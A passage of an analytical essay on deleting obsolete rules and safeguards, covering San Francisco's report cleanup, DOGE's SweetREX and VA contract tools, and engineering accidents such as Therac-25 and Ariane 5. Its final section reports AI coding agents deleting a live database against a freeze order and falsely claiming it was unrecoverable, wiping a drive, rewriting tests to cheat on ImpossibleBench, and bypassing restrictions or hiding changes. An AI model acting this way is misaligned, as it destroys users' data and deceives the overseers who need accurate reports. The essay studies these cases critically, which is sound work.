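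According to the minutes, another ordinance had already removed the requirement for the equal-pay reports that had worried Melgar, so the board took that section out of the bill. It made a similar correction for a section on street fairs. A list of obsolete provisions can go out of date while legislators debate it, so the last check has to be against the code as it stands on the day of the vote.

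### The dispute over surveillance audits

The hardest argument was over a rule that nobody called obsolete. A 2019 city law that regulates how departments use surveillance technology required the controller, the city's chief auditor, to check compliance every year. The ordinance changed this to every five years.

Lee Hepner helped write the 2019 law as an aide to a former supervisor. In San Francisco Public Press' *Provision in megabill could lead to more surveillance in SF*, he objected that the technology was changing too quickly for a five-year wait. He also pointed out that in five years a department could lawfully erase its surveillance data and the time limit for suing it could expire, so an auditor might find a violation that nobody could prove or take to court.

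A reviewer could miss this purpose even with the whole text available, because the words "every year" look like an administrative detail. They matter because of two other deadlines, one for keeping data and one for bringing lawsuits. Hepner knew about the connection because he had worked on the law. A search that followed cross-references would find it only if the audit section cited those deadlines.

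There was also a case for fewer audits. The San Francisco Controller's Office's *Surveillance Technology Report* (2025) concluded that the law does not let the city match its oversight to the risk of each technology, and that the city may be wasting resources by closely monitoring low-risk uses. But it also criticised the exemptions that law enforcement agencies could claim and the lack of any city body responsible for monitoring surveillance. Auditing everything every five years matches oversight to risk no better than auditing everything every year. Auditing high-risk uses annually and the rest less often would have answered both complaints.

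The ordinance kept the longer gap and passed its first reading seven to four on 14 July. The board adopted it by the same margin a week later. Supervisor Shamann Walton, who voted against it, complained that everyone except the public had had a chance to comment.

Ho and colleagues reply that lawyers and departments had examined every provision individually before the city combined them, and that the hearings provided another check. They also argue that the alternative has a poor record. A 2023 San Francisco ordinance meant to reduce reporting burdens abolished two reports and created a new one. The board's own rules call for expiry dates for most advisory bodies, yet a civil grand jury found that more than three-quarters had none.

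This shows that dealing with reports one at a time would have left most of them in place. It is a strong reply to the charge that nobody had looked at the changes, but a weaker one to the supervisors' complaint that they themselves could not judge what they were voting on. The two-week delay led to several changes, so their extra reading was evidently useful. The city could have kept most of the advantages of a large package by splitting it into two ordinances, one for the newspaper racks and defunct agencies and one for changes to active reports.

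### How many reports the city removed

Ho and colleagues write that the ordinance, as enacted, deletes or consolidates 174 of the 528 reports. The City Attorney gave the same total, 140 deletions and 34 modifications, for the June 2025 proposal. The board changed the ordinance several times before enacting it, so the total is unlikely to have stayed the same.

The ordinance's official title lists the subjects it affects, which gives some idea of how much changed. It listed 119 in the version that went to committee in early June 2026, as reproduced by SF Quorum, a website that tracks city legislation. The minutes show 113 at the start of the meeting on 14 July and 111 at the end. These counts can't be converted into numbers of reports, because one subject may cover several reports and the board sometimes changed a report's frequency without restoring it in full.

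News reports don't establish the number enacted either. Mission Local reported that the June 2026 version removed around 150 sections and modified a few dozen, while San Francisco Public Press said the final ordinance eliminated some 140 reports, which again matches the original proposal. The figure of 174 is reliable for the city's proposal. The enacted number is probably close to that, but confirming it would require a count from the final text.

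Ho and colleagues also say that policymakers decided to keep the remaining 354 reports. About 40 of those were never candidates, so officials considered 314 and left them alone in the original proposal.

### What the accuracy tests measured

Researchers measure the accuracy of a search by its precision, the share of its results that are correct, and its recall, the share of the correct items that it finds. If a legal code required twenty obsolete reports and a search for them returned ten items, eight of them correct, the search would have a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%.

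RegLab got its best result on a task where no one had to judge a rule's purpose, because California's legislature had already decided what to remove. In 2021 it told counties to find and redact all racial covenants, clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from living in a house. Santa Clara County had about 80 million pages of records. RegLab and a Princeton researcher adapted a language model to find the clauses, and in tests it reached a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.99.

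Surani and colleagues report that STARA makes leading language models up to three times more accurate on complex statutory research than a general-purpose system. In the US Code, it found more than 11,000 requirements to report to Congress, including thousands missing from the official list kept by the clerk of the House of Representatives.

LaborBench is a harder test because AI systems must report what the law says as well as find it. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months each year comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws in tables. In *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025), Emaan Hariri and Daniel Ho turned these tables into LaborBench's questions, such as whether a given state has a particular rule. They concluded that the systems were useful for preliminary research but fell far short of what vendors had promised for automatic simplification.

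*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), a follow-up from Stanford, tested STARA and two commercial products on the same benchmark. The table shows the share of yes-or-no questions each system answered correctly.

| System | Accuracy on LaborBench |
|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI survey tool | 58% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% |
| Standard system that retrieves passages and then answers | 70% |
| STARA, marked against the government lawyers' tables | 83% |
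| STARA, after correcting omissions in those tables | 92% |

The last row shows that expert lawyers miss things too. About half of STARA's apparent mistakes turned out to be gaps in the human answers. The people who re-marked the answers work in the laboratory that built STARA, so the higher figure would be more convincing if outsiders checked the corrections. Newer language models may do better than the ones tested.

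Even 92% accuracy would be too low for some uses. SweetREX, the federal tool for identifying regulatory text that no statute requires, is used for a roughly similar legal task. At that accuracy, it would misclassify 8,000 of every 100,000 rules, and some of those errors would put rules that statutes require on the list for deletion.

In San Francisco, by contrast, mistakes in the search did little harm. Any obsolete reporting requirement that STARA missed stayed in the code, as it would have without the search, and a lawyer noticed when STARA returned something that wasn't a reporting requirement. The city would have lost this protection if it had treated the search results as a list of rules to delete.

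All these tests measured whether a system could find provisions or say what they require. None measured whether it could tell if a provision's purpose still applies. The San Francisco researchers gave reviewers some clues, such as the date of a provision and signs of outdated language, but people made the decisions. Such clues are weak by themselves. For example, the core of the Administrative Procedure Act has hardly changed since 1946, and agencies use it every day.

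Researchers could use the city's 488 reports, or the rules in past federal reviews, to test how well a model judges purpose. The most informative cases would be the reports that looked obsolete but weren't. A model that proposed deleting most of those would be recognising old text without judging its purpose well, even if it scored highly on LaborBench.

### The 2023 recommendation

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which had earlier commissioned Aldy's study of retrospective review, considered these tools in June 2023. It drew on a report by the law professor Catherine Sharkey, which found that agencies had so far made little use of them. For example, the Transportation Department had experimented with a dashboard based on RegData, but potential users had not tested it and no regulatory action had followed.

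The Conference recommended that federal agencies consider using algorithmic tools to identify rules that are outdated or redundant, contain errors or wrong cross-references, or overlap with other rules. It encouraged agencies to prefer open-source tools where they could and to train the staff who use them. It also recommended that if a tool's analysis influences a decision to amend or repeal a rule, the agency disclose this when it publishes the proposal and explain how the tool contributed.

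The recommendation does not bind federal agencies, let alone states or cities. Its list also combines tasks of very different difficulty. Software can check a cross-reference, but somebody has to know what a rule was for and whether anyone still needs it before calling it outdated. If an agency reported only that it had "used AI to identify outdated rules", the public could not tell which of these tasks the software had done. San Francisco's account is more useful because it shows that STARA produced the list of 528 reports, while named departments and elected supervisors were responsible for deciding whether to keep or remove each one.

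## AI tools that recommend deletion by default

San Francisco used software to list the city's required reports, and city lawyers then asked each department what its reports were for. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) built a tool that recommended which federal rules to delete. DOGE told staff to accept those recommendations unless they could give a reason to keep a rule.

### The plan to remove 100,000 rules

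The Washington Post obtained a slide presentation, dated 1 July 2025, in which DOGE set out its plan to scan about 200,000 federal regulations. Thubron summarises the Post's report in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. Agencies had until 1 September to draw up their own lists with the tool, which DOGE would then combine into a "delete list" of 100,000 rules. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the slides described the rules to be eliminated as "not statutorily required" and set a target date of January 2026. DOGE had settled on deleting half of all regulations before most agencies had drawn up a list, so its estimate could easily have become a quota like South Korea's.

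The tool, later named SweetREX after its main developer, Christopher Sweet, began at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Sweet had recently been a third-year student at the University of Chicago. His early work included a spreadsheet of policy areas where AI suggested that HUD had "overreached", The Independent reported. In August 2025, Sweet told officials from several agencies that SweetREX mainly used Google's Gemini models, according to an extract from Wired in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*.

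By July HUD had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, or more than a hundred per working day. Some of those decisions may have been to keep a section, so the number of deletions could be lower.

### Three or four sentences to keep a rule

More detail emerged in 2026 from HUD records that Democracy Forward, a legal group opposed to the administration's policies, obtained through freedom of information requests. The records, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), describe this process:

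1. The tool compares each section of a department's regulations with the relevant statutes and recommends keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it.
2. Policy staff accept or reject each recommendation in a spreadsheet, and lawyers review the results.
3. The tool uses the spreadsheet to draft the legal notices for the repeals. Lawyers edit these and send them to the White House for review.
4. After the public has commented, the tool sorts the comments into groups of similar arguments. Staff choose which arguments to include, and the tool drafts the final rule.

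Staff received their instructions in late May and early June 2025, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. The instructions start from "the position that the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". How much staff had to write depended on what they decided:

| Tool's finding | Staff decision | Explanation requested | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
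| No statute requires the section | Delete it | None | Review of the section ends |
| No statute requires the section | Keep it | Three or four sentences | Look for parts to delete |
| A statute requires the section | Keep it | None | Look for parts to delete |
| A statute requires the section | Delete it | About one sentence | Review of the section ends |

Agreeing to delete a section always ended its policy review, while keeping one always led to more work. Staff could overrule the tool in one sentence to delete a section, but needed three or four to keep it. Reviewers who were behind schedule therefore had an obvious reason to agree to deletions.

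More time would not have helped staff much when a rule's purpose was hidden. DOGE wanted them to explain why a section's subject was "essential for core mission functions, statutory obligations, or program integrity". An official who vaguely remembered that a rule followed an accident could not honestly write that, and one who knew nothing about the rule would have had nothing to enter. Staff who wanted to keep a rule had to justify keeping it, whereas *State Farm* requires an agency to justify rescinding a rule when the decision is challenged in court.

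The default matters most for rules that nobody can judge. Suppose the tool recommends deleting 1,000 sections, of which 100 still serve a purpose. Staff recognise the purpose of 40 of these and can confirm that 600 of the other sections are obsolete. That leaves 360 sections, 60 of them useful. The agency wrongly deletes those 60 if the default is deletion, and wrongly keeps the other 300 if it isn't. Deletion is the better default here only if losing a useful section does less than five times as much harm as removing an obsolete one does good. DOGE used the same default for every kind of rule, although this condition may hold for reporting requirements and is unlikely to hold for fire safety rules.

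Staff also recommended how much opportunity the public should have to object. The instructions suggested a direct final rule for "clearly obsolete provisions", which skips the usual proposal stage and takes effect unless somebody files a significant objection. A rule with a hidden purpose looks obsolete, so staff would probably choose this faster route for it, and people who knew its purpose would have less time to notice the planned deletion.

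Only one comment may reveal a rule's hidden purpose, and a tool that sorts comments by argument could lose it in a larger group. Sorting this way is still sensible for thousands of copies of the same letter. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* reports that SweetREX could process more than 100,000 comments in less than half an hour. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee said this work often took weeks even when the department was in a hurry.

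### Required, permitted and useful

For each section, the tool answered yes or no to whether a statute required it. But a statute can permit a regulation without requiring it. For example, the FAA's broad power to set aircraft safety standards probably permits the lavatory ashtray rule but doesn't require it. The tool could therefore correctly answer no for a rule that still serves a purpose.

Congress often leaves the details to agencies, so many useful regulations would fail this test if a reviewer took them one at a time. Suppose a statute tells a housing agency to make sure subsidised flats are safe, and the agency writes one section on handrails and another on wiring. The statute requires some safety standards but mentions neither handrails nor wiring, so a reviewer could truthfully mark each section "not required" and leave the agency with no standards.

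A more accurate model would not solve this problem. If 10% of the 100,000 rules on DOGE's list still did some good, even a tool that never misread a statute would list those 10,000 for deletion. It would also keep any useless rule that a statute required.

DOGE did give the model other grounds for deletion. Its nine criteria, which it said came from *Loper Bright* and a presidential order of February 2025, included doubts about whether a rule was constitutional, the use of racial classifications, and text that merely repeated a statute. Three were about economic harm, including one for rules whose costs to private parties "appear to outweigh public benefits". None was about whether the problem a rule addressed still existed.

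DOGE's slide on the model's inputs lists only the text of the relevant statutes. The model would not have been given the notice in which the FAA explained its ashtray requirement, for example. Statutes seldom record what a regulation costs or how many accidents it has prevented. To weigh costs against benefits, the model would have had to rely on the regulation's wording and whatever it had learned in training.

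### The case for the tool

Supporters can defend the statutory test even if some of the rules it removes are useful. Voters can replace members of Congress but not the officials who write regulations, so these officials arguably shouldn't keep requirements in force that Congress never imposed. Congress can enact any removed rule that is worth having. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) describes "enormous potential" in using AI to find regulations that duplicate each other or depart from their statutes.

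This argument is persuasive when an agency has exceeded its powers. It is weaker when Congress deliberately told an agency to work out the details. An agency that deletes all the resulting rules because no statute spells them out may be disregarding what Congress wanted.

DOGE also stressed on one of its slides that "Agency Policy and Legal Teams Make All The Decisions". Staff could keep a section that no statute required if it was "necessary for another reason", so an official who knew why aircraft have ashtrays could have saved the ashtray rule. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation calls DOGE's advice to leave decisions to people sage but wonders whether agencies will follow it. It also warns that even a minor AI error could lead a court to strike down a final rule. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* objects that staff had to treat the recommendations as "presumptively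 correct".

Human review is a useful safeguard when staff know more than the model, for instance about a rule they apply every week. It adds much less when a rule's purpose is hidden, because the reviewer is missing the same information as the model.

DOGE's economic case was weaker than its constitutional one. DOGE claimed the plan could be worth $3.3 trillion a year. The Cato Institute, which favours deregulation, explains that DOGE reached this figure by adding estimates of compliance costs, lost investment, lost sales and enforcement spending, then halving the total because it expected to remove half the rules. Several of these estimates overlap, and the total leaves out the benefits of regulation.

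Cato also notes that some rules cost far more than others. In 2024, 47% of the violations cited under one set of banking rules involved a single section that makes up 1.5% of the text. That section sets deadlines for investigating disputed card charges. It carries out an express purpose of Congress, so it should survive the statutory test. Cato concludes that most of the burden comes from rules in active use. If so, DOGE could not be right both that the rules on its list were useless and that deleting them would save trillions.

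### Misread statutes

According to Thubron, a HUD employee said the tool had made several errors. In several places it had misread complex statutory language and wrongly reported that the people who drafted HUD's regulations had misunderstood the law. A reviewer without legal training would find such a mistake hard to catch because it comes with a legal explanation.

The spreadsheets could also make the results look more exact than they were. One gave a percentage for how far each regulation failed to comply, but Wired could not find out how the tool calculated it.

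One employee's account doesn't show how common the errors were. Democracy Forward asked agencies for the results of any tests of their AI systems but was still waiting for a meaningful response to most of its requests. A person familiar with the HUD records told FedScoop that a model may produce the outcome its users prefer. If that happened here, the mistakes would tend to favour deletion, and the default would make staff less likely to correct them.

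### What agencies actually repealed

DOGE almost certainly missed its target of eliminating 100,000 rules. When the Post reported the plan in July 2025, a White House spokesman replied that "no single plan has been approved or green-lit". A year later, the administration published a plan to eliminate 702 rules (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*). That is less than 1% of the target, and it counts only planned repeals.

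The comparison is rough because a single planned repeal may cover many sections that DOGE would have counted separately. But agencies issued only 2,441 regulations in 2025, by the GW Regulatory Studies Center's count. Even if every one had been a repeal, each would have had to remove about 41 rules to reach the target. There seems to be no official count of the rules agencies have removed.

SweetREX's contribution is even less clear. The released records do not show that HUD rescinded any rule on the tool's advice, and FedScoop's source said that one could not tell from the Federal Register either. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had deployed the tool, and the department's public inventory of AI uses does not list it. In *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, Skerry also found it unclear whether DOGE had used SweetREX in its deregulation work.

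AI has reportedly contributed to repeals at two other agencies. According to Thubron, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used DOGE's tool to write "100% of deregulations", though this doesn't mean the tool chose what to repeal. Democracy Forward reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs released records confirming that it had used AI to repeal guidance documents, which generally explain an agency's policies without having the force of law.

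### The veterans department's contracts

The VA also used an AI tool to review its contracts, and more is known about this tool's prompts and what the department cancelled. As with a rule, the reviewers had to work out what the department would lose without each contract. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the tool's code and the list of contracts it flagged.

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, joined DOGE's work at the VA on 17 March 2025 and wrote the first version of the contract-review tool the next day. President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Lavingia's code gave a language model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia instructed the model to label a contract "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel it, if the contract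 did not directly support patient care. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

The model listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were available in public databases. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected these errors, and that he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

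Other mistakes came from the instructions. The model flagged internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That is true, but the VA can't run hospitals without the internet. The instruction, like the statutory test at HUD, could produce a correct answer that was a poor reason to cancel anything.

In one case the model labelled every field of a contract "not found" and recommended cancellation anyway, partly because it had no "evidence that it involves essential medical procedures". The contract paid for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. Its text called the lifts critical safety devices, presumably on pages that the model didn't see.

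DOGE's revisions pushed the prompt further toward flagging contracts. ProPublica found that the only clarifications made in response to past errors dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few. Lavingia thought one set of instructions had probably come from a colleague's complaint that an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough".

ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA later cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in research on cancer treatments. The VA might have cancelled some of these without the tool. In a letter on the website of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025), two senators critical of the cuts counted more than 650 cancelled contracts by the end of May. But the VA had announced 585 cancellations on 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia arrived, so the tool probably did not cause most of them.

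The VA had first planned to cancel more than 870 contracts. After the list leaked in February, people saw that some of the contracts covered services such as suicide prevention, and the VA paused some cancellations and reversed others. The correction took only days because people could see the whole list and recognise what the contracts were for. Other losses were less visible. ProPublica reported testimony from Benjamin Ambrose, whose job under one cancelled contract had been to fix computer errors that kept veterans from receiving benefits. Ambrose said nobody was left at the VA to do this.

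The VA says its experts and senior managers reviewed each decision at several levels and that the cancellations will not harm veterans. Lavingia also said no contract ended "without human review", and that he would never recommend simply following his code's output. But before the tool existed, some VA staff had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. It is unclear whether similar limits applied to the contracts the tool flagged. An employee who already knew why a hospital needs ceiling lifts could explain it in 255 characters, but a few hours might be too little time for someone who first had to find out.

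## Accidents after safeguards were removed, kept or bypassed

Nobody can rerun the VA's year with the cancelled contracts still in place, but engineers investigating an accident can sometimes run the same machine or program until it fails again. This lets them trace a cause more closely than most studies of regulation can. After the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996, searchers found its guidance units near the launch pad. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), investigators read the units' memory and reproduced the failure in simulation.

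Two of the four accidents below happened after people removed a safeguard or left it out of a new design. The other two happened because people kept software that no longer did anything useful.

### The interlocks missing from the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25s gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

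AECL and a French partner based an earlier model, the Therac-20, on an older machine that worked without a computer. They kept the older machine's hardware interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from turning on when something is wrong. When AECL designed the Therac-25 alone, it left out some of these interlocks and relied on software instead. Leveson and Turner note that other companies were also deciding that hardware interlocks were not worth the expense.

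Two of the overdoses happened in 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in the same way:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron.
2. The software began setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up.
4. One part of the program registered the correction and positioned the equipment for electrons. Another part missed it and left the beam set for X-rays.
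5. The program did not compare the two settings, and the screen displayed "beam ready".

The first patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. The second patient died within three weeks.

The Therac-20 had the same software error. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 used for teaching blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week whenever a new class started, then ran for months without trouble. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger worked out that students were triggering the error by editing the settings in unusual ways. Each time, the machine's protective circuits had stopped the beam from turning on, which had seemed like a nuisance to the people using it.

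AECL's engineers must have known in general what interlocks were for, so they could have passed Chesterton's test, but they did not know that the Therac-20's interlocks were compensating for a fault in software they were about to reuse. The software looked safe because no one had been injured, which was due in large part to the hardware. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared code. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and gave no justification for its estimate that the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode was four in a billion.

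A trial period might not have revealed the danger either. Therac-25s had been operating since 1983, apparently without incident, and the Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident.

Hardware safeguards can also protect against faults that nobody has found yet. In January 1987 a different software error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. An AECL manager said that changes planned after the Tyler accidents, but not yet installed, would have prevented it. The changes included a circuit that could shut down the beam independently of the software. A reviewer who considered only known faults would undervalue such a circuit. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant, but other users of the machine disagreed.

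After the Tyler accidents, AECL first told hospitals to take the cap off the key that moved the cursor up and to insulate the switch underneath, but its letter did not describe the defect or the hazard. The US Food and Drug Administration objected and made the company send another letter. A technician who had only the first letter might reasonably have put the cap back. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that nobody undoes them by accident.

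They also warn against blaming any accident on a single cause, and they had to infer much about AECL's software development from letters and testimony. The evidence about the interlocks is stronger, because two machines contained the same error and the one with interlocks did not hurt anyone. Leveson (2017) reported in *The Therac-25* that engineers still often replace hardware backups with software.

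### Two identical lines in OpenSSL

Debian is a version of the Linux operating system, and OpenSSL is a library that many programs use for encryption. To make keys that nobody can guess, OpenSSL mixes unpredictable data into a pool and generates random numbers from it. In 2006, programmers who checked their software with Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, were getting many warnings about OpenSSL. The warnings traced back to two identical lines of code that sometimes read memory before any program had assigned it a value.

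The first line added data to the pool, including the random data that OpenSSL got from the operating system. The second, in the function that gave out random numbers, added whatever was already in the memory where the result would go. That data had little or no value.

*Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) reproduces the exchange that followed on OpenSSL's mailing list. A Debian maintainer asked about removing both lines and admitted having "no idea what effect this really has" on the random number generator. Someone with an OpenSSL email address replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them."

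Debian removed both. The only input that still varied between keys was the number that the operating system gives each running program. This left only 32,767 possible keys for each type and size used to log in to other computers, and an attacker could try them all.

Debian released the faulty version on 17 September 2006 and announced the problem on 13 May 2008 (Weimer, 2008, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*). By then, people had copied weak keys to computers that had never run the faulty software, so attackers could break into those too (Edge, 2008, *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*).

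The first line's purpose was hard to see because the second line looked the same and was known to be dispensable. OpenSSL's developers had already provided a way to switch off the second line for a similar checking tool. Hudson's *The actual change* (2008) says that the second line was safe to remove but the first "most certainly was not". Hudson himself missed the difference when he first read Debian's change.

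The consequences were also hard to see, because each program still produced numbers that looked random, even though two computers could easily produce the same ones. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught this. Luciano Bello apparently discovered the fault by accident, when he was generating prime numbers and kept getting duplicates.

The maintainer had done more or less what Chesterton asks. He knew he didn't understand the code and asked people who should have understood it. But his message quoted the two lines without naming the functions they belonged to, and Cox suspects the developers replied without looking them up. One of Cox's readers objected that the reply approved a change for debugging, not for the version everyone would use, and Cox agreed that it could be read that way. An AI system that asks a busy department whether it can delete section 12(b) could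 get an equally unreliable yes. It would get a better answer if it showed the department the whole passage before and after the change.

Valgrind's warnings were accurate but a poor reason to delete the line. According to Cox, the person who first reported them to Debian had proposed a narrower fix that would have worked.

Debian restored the first line and left the second disabled. By 2010 the code included a comment explaining that the second line was a small source of unpredictability, but in *Valgrind patch leftovers* (Roeckx 2013) the maintainer was still defending the line's removal against a user who thought the change unsafe.

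### A function Ariane 5 no longer needed

Ariane 5 used almost the same guidance software as its predecessor, Ariane 4. One function calculated the guidance unit's orientation before launch, while the rocket stood still. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

On earlier Ariane rockets, this feature let controllers restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature.

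On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 had, so the alignment function produced a number too large for the space the software allowed. The error made the guidance unit shut down. Its backup, which ran identical software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then misread an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

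The Inquiry Board found that engineers had kept the function "for commonality reasons", presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. Keeping it was an avoidable mistake, because the function's purpose was on record and anyone who looked it up would have learned that it no longer applied.

Engineers could also have prevented the accident without removing the function. They had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload and because they believed the values could not grow large enough to matter. The Board found no explanation of this choice in the source code. Nobody had tested the guidance unit with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the Board concluded would have exposed the fault.

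ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists the Board's advice to switch the function off immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight unless the rocket needs it. Under this default, anyone who wants to keep a function running must show that it is needed. This suits a rocket because running software can cause harm without anyone deciding to use it, whereas San Francisco's rules on vaudeville houses have no effect until somebody tries to enforce them. Switching a function off in flight is also less drastic than deleting it, since engineers can still use it on the ground.

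### Nine years of unused code at Knight Capital

Software that is no longer running can be dangerous too, if something can start it again. In 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million this way. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, investigated. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the sequence:

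- **2003:** Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- **2005:** Programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a customer's order. They did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
- **July 2012:** Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.
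- **1 August 2012:** Customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it had filled them.

Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades.

Knight had kept useless code for nine years, but it had also removed a safeguard when it moved the counter. The move would have been harmless if nothing could have started Power Peg again. The easiest time to delete the code was probably 2003, when the people who had just stopped using it still knew how it worked. The same may be true of laws, because the legislature's lawyers know which provisions depend on an agency when it is abolished, while someone reviewing the statutes thirty years later has to find out.

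Knight's attempt to undo the change made things worse. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, but incoming orders still carried the reused setting, so those servers began running the old Power Peg code as well. A government could have a similar problem if it restored a repealed rule after changing the definitions the rule relied on. Reversible trials are therefore safer if officials track everything that has changed since the deletion.

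The SEC's account comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. But it gives a specific sequence of events that explains why seven servers worked and the eighth did not.

### What accident reports leave out

In each case, somebody could have discovered the danger without knowing in advance what the code or the interlock was doing.

| Case | What could have revealed the danger | Basis |
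|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Finding out why the Therac-20 kept blowing fuses | Borger did this after the Tyler accidents |
| OpenSSL | Showing the developers the whole file before and after the change | Cox's judgement |
| Ariane 5 | Simulating a flight with the new rocket's trajectory | The Inquiry Board's finding |
| Knight Capital | Retesting Power Peg in 2005, or having a second person check the servers in 2012 | The SEC's finding |

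Most of these checks involve running or observing the system as well as reading about it. An AI system that can run software can check code this way, but one that reads regulations usually can't test what would happen without them.

The checks also look more obvious now than they would have at the time. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board reported on the one failure that reviewers missed, but it acknowledged that reviewers on a project of that size deal successfully with thousands of potential failures.

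These accidents cannot show how often removing a safeguard is dangerous, because investigators write reports about failures. If two removals killed somebody, the two reports would read the same whether engineers had removed ten interlocks or 1,000. The reports also cannot show whether keeping old code is safer on average than deleting it, because nobody investigates an obsolete function that ran harmlessly for twenty years, or one that an engineer deleted without incident. Removing the second OpenSSL line did little or no known harm, and such removals rarely attract close study. This one did only because the first line was removed with it.

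### Deletions by coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write, change and run software for a user. They often come across a failing test, a permission check or an unfamiliar file and have to decide whether it matters.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin said publicly that an AI agent made by Replit had deleted a live database even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

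Later that year, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported losing the contents of an entire drive after asking it to clear a project's cache of temporary files. The agent ran the delete command on the wrong location. A limit on which folders it could delete would have prevented this, but better judgement about what the files were for would not have, because the agent was already right that the cache was expendable.

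These stories have the same weakness as accident reports, because users seldom report it when an agent correctly deletes an outdated test. But developers can run an agent thousands of times and count its mistakes, which nobody can do with a radiation machine.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often AI agents cheat on programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. An agent can pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by rewriting the tests. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. This is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks to elicit cheating and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

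*Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company introduced in April 2026. It reports that the model behaved destructively in 18–25% of the tests set in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, compared with 40–48% for the earlier Opus 4.6. These rates are higher than one would expect in normal use because the evaluators had written the beginning of the model's response. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. At that rate, ten million responses could still include up to 1,000 detected attempts, plus any that the monitoring missed.

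None of these figures measures how often an agent deletes a check because it wrongly believes the check is useless. *ImpossibleBench* measures cheating, and a count of destructive actions can combine cheating, honest mistakes and misdirected commands.

### Misjudging a restriction and disregarding it

The Debian maintainer removed a line of code because he wrongly thought it did almost nothing. He would surely have kept it if someone had explained what it did. An AI agent can make the same mistake with a test or a permission check. It can also bypass a restriction it fully understands, because the restriction blocks its task.

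The second kind of behaviour can be a form of what Anthropic's researchers call agentic misalignment, in which a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions. Their examples include an agent that altered records and one that hid a code change. To tell the two kinds apart, developers can repeat the task with the restriction's purpose explained. If the agent now leaves the restriction alone, it had probably misjudged it before. If it carries on, better documentation will not solve the problem, and developers will need to limit what the agent can do, monitor it, or train it differently, perhaps by teaching it the reasons for rules.

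The Replit case looks more like disregard, since Lemkin had explicitly ordered a freeze and its purpose was obvious. But the agent may instead have lost track of the order. Asking it afterwards would not settle the question, because its explanation could be plausible but false.

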